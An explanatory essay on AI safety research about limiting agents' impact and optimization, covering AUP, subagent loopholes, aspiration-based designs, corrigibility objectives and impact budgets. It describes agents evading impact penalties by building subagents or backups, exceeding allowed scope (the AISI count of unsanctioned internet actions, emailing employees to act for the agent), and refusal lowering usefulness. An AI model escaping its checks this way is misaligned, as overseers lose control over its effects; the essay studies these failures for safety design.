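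"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" sets three conditions for a method that lets people switch an agent from one goal to another. The agent shouldn't try to cause or prevent the switch, it should preserve its ability to be switched later, and it should have accurate beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. According to the paper, no known design met all three, but a solution might also lead to an agent with no incentive to change how much computing power it has.

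AUP looks like a partial solution because it penalizes an agent for becoming more capable. But AUP can't reliably keep an effort limit in place if the agent can get around AUP with a subagent.

### A backup that hides the impact

Armstrong also noticed a problem with comparing an agent's effects to what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose two AIs share the job of clearing a forest for a road, and each would finish it alone if the other stopped. Clearing the forest has an impact of 100, and finishing a day late makes a difference of 1.

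The first AI measures its impact by comparing what happens with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In that case the second AI would have cleared the whole forest a day late, so the first AI's measured impact is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for the second AI. Their measured impacts add up to 2, although together they have caused a change of 100.

An agent might create this situation itself by building, during one task, a backup that would take over if it stopped. Building the backup may not count as much extra impact, because the two agents together do only what the first would have done alone. When the next task begins, the backup already exists, so both agents count their impact as nearly zero.

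Comparing the result with a world in which neither AI acts would give the correct figure of 100, but the designers have to know to treat the two AIs as a unit. A baseline in which the first agent was never switched on works if that agent built the backup, since the backup wouldn't exist either, but not if the designers installed both AIs themselves.

They could instead penalize the agent during the first task for the backup's effect on later tasks. But planning across tasks also gives an agent a reason to set up a weather-control system.

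### A subagent that gains power

Armstrong's post *Appendix*, about how a subagent could get powerful, gives an example in which AUP first works and then fails. A robot stands in a very long corridor and earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that steps onto one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

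The designers want the robot to walk. They use AUP with one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that nobody can reach without teleporting. Suppose a reward loses 10 per cent of its value for each turn of delay. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs one more turn to teleport, so its attainable value for the red button is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A step closer would raise this to 0.81, and a step away would lower it to 0.656. If the penalty weight is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter.

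If there are spare parts nearby, it has a better plan:

1. It builds a second robot without moving any closer to a teleporter. Its quickest route to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter itself, so its attainable value stays at 0.729.
2. It switches the second robot on. In a later version of the example, the second robot waits for two turns so that it can't help or hinder the first one during the comparison.
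3. The second robot walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button.
4. The first robot does nothing from then on. AUP compares each of its actions with doing nothing, so the penalty is exactly zero whatever the second robot does.

A baseline in which the first robot never acted is somewhat stricter, because the penalty continues after step 4. The second robot then has to keep the first one's measured ability at its original level. It could do this by promising to teleport the first robot to the red button if asked, and the first robot never asks.

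Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, found that some restrictions remain with this baseline, but they are much weaker. The first robot has to avoid becoming *able* to press the red button more easily, while the second can walk past the button as long as it doesn't press it. This works only if the first robot gives up some control over the second, because being able to order it onto the button would count as the first robot's own ability to press it.

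### Which measures a subagent escapes

In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of impact measures, Naiff and Goel explain the difference by calling a measure *indexical* if it depends on what one particular agent can do. AUP and relative reachability are indexical, while Armstrong and Levinstein's chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, are not. A change in the pressure counts the same whichever robot caused it.

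Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for losing abilities. Armstrong found that a subagent doesn't help the agent escape this penalty when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. If a robot gives its only legs to an independent subagent, the robot can reach fewer states and is penalized. If the subagent obeys the robot, the robot keeps its abilities, which is what the penalty is meant to ensure. Naiff and Goel point out that a subagent can still gain power, which relative reachability never restricted. A very powerful agent can do a lot of damage while keeping most states within reach.

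AUP is the most vulnerable to subagents because it also tries to limit gains in the agent's ability. Armstrong judged that subagents mostly neutralize that limit. In his extreme case, the original agent is boxed inside a powerful machine that is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise. The agent's measured abilities therefore stay the same, while the machine can gather any amount of power.

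Banning subagents wouldn't be enough, because an agent can do something similar by restricting its own future actions. If a robot makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk past the red button without becoming more able to press it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to do the work.

### Attempts to repair AUP

The most direct repair would be to count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but this doesn't work for every subagent. Armstrong's might be a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried to reach the red button. If the penalty counted everybody's abilities instead, a commenter warned, the agent might try to stop people from becoming too good at one of the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents.

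Looking several turns ahead helps restrict the subagent in some versions of AUP. The measure assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy during those turns. If that policy is to do nothing, which the agent intends to do anyway, the subagent can't tell the hypothetical turns from the real ones and has to keep to some restrictions in both. With other policies, the agent can program the subagent to keep the measured abilities steady while the agent follows the assumed policy, and to act freely once the agent departs from it.

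Turner called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. He proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal and penalizing any increase in the agent's ability to achieve it. In the corridor, this means measuring access to the blue button. A subagent that can teleport to the button makes the agent's goal easier to achieve, so the measure should detect it.

Armstrong replied that the agent can exploit the comparison with pausing for one turn. Suppose the subagent will be ready at the end of turn 10 if the agent keeps building, and at the end of turn 11 if it pauses once. The agent programs the subagent to waste turn 11 in the first case and to start immediately in the second. The subagent begins work on turn 12 either way, so building looks no more useful than pausing and carries no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty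 stays at zero.

Turner's version therefore removes the difference between the auxiliary goals and the real one, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the comparison with doing nothing. Turner basically accepted Armstrong's diagnosis but thought the problem might come from a design choice that could be fixed, as with earlier objections. When he finished his series on impact in 2020, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks with agents below human level, but only a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

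### With both limits in place

The earlier example of five ways to paint a car can show how much a second limit helps. The agent is a quantilizer at $q = 0.4$ that uses scores after the impact penalty, and the impact measure still overlooks the secret plan. We now add a sixth plan, in which the agent hands the job to a maximizer, and reduce the base probability of ordinary painting to make room for it.

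If the measure counts the maximizer's effects, the maximizer chooses the secret plan, which does 10,000 points of harm. If the measure covers only the first agent, as AUP may, the maximizer can ignore the penalty and use the self-replicating painters, which do 1,000,000 points of harm.

| Base probability of handing over the job | Expected harm if the measure counts the maximizer's effects | Expected harm if it covers only the first agent |
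|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 37.5 | 2,512.5 |
| 0.2 | 5,012.5 | 500,012.5 |

Each limit only partly makes up for the other's failures. A quantilizer will rarely hand work to another agent if people rarely do so, even when the impact measure misses the handover completely. A measure that counts every agent's effects restrains the maximizer, but the maximizer then searches that measure for flaws as hard as it can. If a satisficer is combined with attainable utility preservation (AUP), a single subagent could escape both limits.

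Neither kind of limit seems to come with a proof that everything the agent builds will keep to it. A practical reason for some optimism is that the easiest agent for an AI to make is a copy of itself, and a copy has the same limits. To make one without them, the AI would probably have to train a new system and then face the problem of getting that system to do what the AI wants. But this is much less of an obstacle if the agent can rent a model that somebody else has already trained.

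## Designs that apply both limits

The quantilizer with an impact penalty was an invented example, but researchers have worked out designs that limit both how an agent chooses and what it changes. Most don't simply add one limit to the other. The designs differ in what the agent still maximizes and in who decides when it has done enough.

### A target instead of a maximum

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research helped to start, designs agents that don't maximize any function of the state of the world. Its opening post, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), argues that nobody may ever write an objective that is safe to maximize. People instead give the agent an *aspiration*, a set of constraints such as "buy three to four apples on average". An aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, unlike a satisficer's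 threshold, which a million apples would pass.

The difficulty is to turn a target for the whole task into a choice at each step. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) explains the method with a household robot that goes shopping. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always works, but public transport gets it there in time only two times out of three. At the market it buys either three or six apples. Before it moves, it works out the lowest and highest average number of apples it could still get after each action:

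| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is an average of exactly 2.5 apples. The robot then goes through these steps:

1. It gives each action its own target, as close to 2.5 as that action allows. This is 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.
2. It picks one action with a target of at most 2.5 and one with a target of at least 2.5.
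3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average to 2.5. If it picked walking and staying at home, it walks five times out of six.
4. It acts, sees where it ends up, and converts the target to fit the new situation.

If the robot takes public transport, its target of 2.5 apples is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market it can get between 3 and 6 apples, so it aims for 3.75, which is a quarter of the way along that range. It arrives in time on two trips out of three, so its average is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5. The post proves that the average matches the target whenever the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

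But an agent that has to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could achieve the right average by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with carefully chosen probabilities. The algorithm makes this less likely by preferring actions that can still reach the target. If it picks an action that can't, it settles for the end of that action's range nearest the target, and from then on behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer. The post suggests using two more moderate policies to set the ends of the range, though the agent could then accept fewer targets.

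*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. In its example, an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The agent chooses one candidate action freely and several others that pull the average back towards the target, then takes the freely chosen action as often as the target allows.

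### Choosing among the actions that meet the target

Low impact can guide the choice among actions that meet the target. If the shopping robot's target is three to four apples, both walking and public transport can meet it, so the robot can choose whichever is safer.

Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria, including *disordering potential*, which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future. Like AUP, it depends on what the agent would be able to do, so it discourages gaining power. But it doesn't distinguish important disorder from trivial disorder. Controlling thirty light switches allows 30 bits of disorder and controlling a dam gate allows one, so by this criterion it is safer to give the agent control of the dam. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which the agent could learn by watching people.

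An agent that drove such a criterion as low as possible would have the same problem as a maximizer with an impact penalty. The project found a mild case of this in a small example, in which a robot has seven days to harvest 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. The project tried two simple criteria meant to keep the robot from doing anything extreme. When the robot minimized one of them, it picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. When it minimized the other, it picked none for four days, then two, six and six on the last three.

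The project therefore uses the criteria only to shift the odds. If $g_j(a)$ is how badly action $a$ does on criterion $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the agent draws a candidate with probability

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the criteria have no influence, and at a very high $\beta$ the agent simply minimizes them. Designers can set $\beta$ so that the most likely action is a fixed number of times as likely as the least likely one.

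Suppose that number is 7 and ten actions meet the target. If a flaw in the criteria makes one action look very safe, the agent could choose it with a probability of up to 44 per cent. The agent would still choose an action that the criteria correctly rate as the worst with a probability of at least 1.6 per cent, which gives at least a 79 per cent chance of taking it at least once over 100 such decisions. If 1,000 actions meet the target, the probability of choosing the action that wrongly looks safe is at most 0.7 per cent.

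The protection therefore depends on harmful actions being a small share of the actions that meet the target. Dima and colleagues think a randomly chosen action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That may be true of shopping, but it isn't obvious for difficult tasks, where few actions work. Unlike a quantilizer, the aspiration-based agent doesn't need a trusted base distribution, but it also lacks the quantilizer's guarantee. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its target, but they offer the safety criteria only as heuristics.

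The approach makes agents considerably less useful. People have to know how much is enough, which is easy for apples but hard for medical research. The planning method requires a finite model of the task with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) tried an earlier version that learned by trial and error. That version showed promise in multi-armed bandits, which are simple repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, but fell short in more complex settings. The project also aims to hard-code the decision rule, which excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network. It does not address the problem of subagents, in which an agent gets somebody else to maximize for it.

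### Safety objectives in a fixed order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the maximizer but gives it five separate objectives. The aim is a *corrigible* agent, meaning one that lets people correct it and switch it off. In order of priority, the objectives are:

1. Propose an action and wait for a person to approve it.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
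4. Have a low impact, according to a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything.
5. Do the task, for a reward that always lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these objectives, with the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in descending order. They have to be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure on safety:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

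Here $|c_{\min}|$ acts as the smallest impact that the agent has to avoid. If it is 0.1 and $B$ is 1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all three conditions. Going from the worst to the best result on the task then adds 2 points, while an impact of 0.1 subtracts 2.1.

Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy for such an agent always waits for approval, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth, has no measured impact, and does as well at the task as these priorities permit. People benefit on average if the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action would do worse than a shutdown, and if a shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

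This is a very strict impact limit. In the earlier paint example, painting the square had an impact of 1/4. With the weights above, the penalty for that would be 5.25 points, more than the task could ever be worth. An agent that could choose what to propose would therefore propose doing nothing, unless the designers removed the unpainted square from the auxiliary goals.

The single-round formula defines "doing nothing" as leaving everything unchanged, so it also compares the world after an action with the world before it. An agent that applied the formula literally could have the same reason to interfere with somebody's sushi as an agent whose baseline is the starting state.

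The design has no effort limit in the sense used here. A cap on the reward keeps the task from outweighing safety, but the agent still maximizes the total, which includes the impact term. In this example that term has 21 times the weight of the task, so the agent has a strong reason to find proposals that the measure wrongly rates as harmless. The main protection against these proposals is the person who approves each action. This is also the design's main drawback, because an agent that needs 1,000 steps to repair a program would ask for permission 1,000 times.

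### What the proofs assume

A real agent would have to learn the five objectives from data and would get them slightly wrong. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the error. The abstract describes this error as mean-squared, which is an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation. Such a limit is much harder to achieve, because a learned measure can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few unusual actions, which are the ones a maximizer would look for.

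The version for many rounds has a further condition. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$, so that a reward one round later counts for $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest of the three margins by which the safety objectives outweigh what ranks below them. The theorem requires

$$\Delta > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\big)$$

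But the weights limit how large $\Delta$ can be. The margin for impact is never more than $\alpha_4$, so $\alpha_4$ is at least $\Delta$. Both $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are larger than $\alpha_4$, and $\alpha_1$ must exceed $\alpha_3$ by at least $\Delta$. The sum in brackets is therefore more than $5\Delta$, and the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/11.

An agent with such a low $\gamma$ hardly plans ahead, since a reward two rounds later counts for less than 1 per cent of a reward now. The robot in Armstrong's corridor had a discount factor of 0.9. Nayebi suggests that future versions could widen the gaps between the weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but this wouldn't help here, because the limit of 1/11 holds for any choice of weights.

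The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At $\gamma = 0.09$ and ten rounds, it contains a factor of about 2.8 billion, so even a tiny error would leave it uninformative. The guarantee that people benefit also requires every safe round to be as useful as the most useful round possible, and even then the formula leaves no room for error. The result for a single round is therefore informative, but the one for many rounds provides almost no information about agents that carry out long tasks.

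Nayebi assumes that every subagent (any program the agent starts) inherits the same five objectives word for word. If an attacker changes those objectives, no general method can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a method would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which is impossible. It is feasible, however, to check whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

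### Raising the impact budget step by step

Turner's proposal to start with a low allowance and raise it until the agent is useful makes people, and not the agent, responsible for deciding what is good enough. He later worked out when this is safe. Let $U$ be the task score of a plan, $I$ its measured impact and $R$ the budget. The constrained form makes the budget a hard limit:

$$\max_\pi\ U(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\pi) \le R$$

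The scaled form makes it an exchange rate between impact and score:

$$\max_\pi\ U(\pi) - \frac{I(\pi)}{R}$$

If doing nothing is the only plan without impact, both agents do nothing when the budget is very small. They become ordinary maximizers once the budget is large enough.

What happens in between depends on the size of the steps. Suppose an agent has four ways to deal with the car, and the impact measure barely registers poisonous fumes:

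| Plan | Task score | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One coat | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Two coats | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Two coats of a poisonous paint | 0.97 | 3.9 |

The designers start with a budget of 1 and double it each time:

| Budget | Choice in the constrained form | Choice in the scaled form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2 | One coat | Do nothing |
| 4 | Poisonous paint | One coat |
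| 8 | Poisonous paint | Two coats |
| 16 | Poisonous paint | Poisonous paint |

In the constrained form, raising the budget from 2 to 4 takes the agent from a thin but harmless coat straight to the poisonous paint. The designers would have had to try a budget between 3 and 3.9 to see the plan they wanted. The scaled form produces that plan over a wider range of budgets, because the agent switches to a plan with a higher impact only when the budget reaches the extra impact divided by the extra score. Ordinary painting with two coats becomes the best choice at a budget of 4.5, and the poisonous paint replaces it only at 0.9/0.07, or about 12.9.

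Turner found a condition that guarantees such a gap. Suppose task scores lie between 0 and 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score. Then the budget at which a catastrophe becomes the best choice is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the budget at which a reasonable plan does. Doubling the budget is then safe if the designers stop at the first reasonable plan. In the example, using the poisonous paint has only 1.3 times the measured impact of ordinary painting, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

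To use this result, designers need good grounds to believe that the measure puts catastrophes far away, but they don't need to list every plan. Because the gap is only relative, they also need a safe starting point, such as Turner's paperclip unit.

The agent is still a maximizer at each setting. In the scaled form, it ignores small gains that need a lot of extra impact, which looks like mild optimization, but it still pursues any gain that adds no impact. The mildness comes from the designers' decision to stop raising the budget, and they can judge only the results they see. If the fumes take years to make anyone ill, the designers may think the poisonous paint is an excellent result.

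This makes the agent less useful, because it goes through a series of trials in which it does nothing or does the job badly. Such trials are acceptable for a car, but not for surgery, where half an operation may be worse than none. The designers would also have to repeat the trials after every upgrade. Suppose a more capable model finds a dangerous plan with a score of 0.99 and a measured impact of 3.2. The new model would choose that plan immediately at a budget of 8, which was fine for the old model.

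### Language-model agents

Companies that run language models as agents already use rough versions of both limits. They cap the amount of reasoning, the number of steps or the running time, and restrict which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach. These restrictions don't measure how hard the agent optimizes or how much it changes in the world, as the theoretical limits are meant to.

A cap on reasoning, like any limit on computing time, doesn't rule out harmful actions that take little computation. An agent that has to free up disk space can delete a company's customer records with one short command. A tight cap could even make the deletion more likely, because checking whether anyone still needs the files also takes reasoning.

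Permissions would prevent the deletion if the agent had no access to the records. But a permission allows an action regardless of its consequences. An agent allowed to edit one shared settings file can bring down every service that reads it. An agent allowed to send email can ask an employee to do something the agent isn't permitted to do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in runs from July 2026. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the result is compatible with an underlying rate between roughly 4 and 15 per cent. Nothing stopped these actions, which is good evidence that an agent's sanctioned scope doesn't reliably limit its impact by itself.

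The count is a poor measure of impact, because opening a harmless web page and damaging somebody's server would each count as one action. It also doesn't show whether the agents crossed the line because they were searching hard for a way to succeed or because crossing it was the easiest thing to do. A tighter cap on reasoning might help in the first case but probably not in the second. The rates of unrequested actions in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, have the same problems.

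To separate the effects of the two limits, testers could give the same model the same tasks with a high and a low cap on reasoning, each with wide and narrow permissions. They would need to record how much damage each run did and how much of the task it completed. If they recorded only damage, an agent that refused every task would look safest. Overman and Bayati's software test showed that caution can greatly reduce the number of problems solved, even with a more refined method than a fixed permission.
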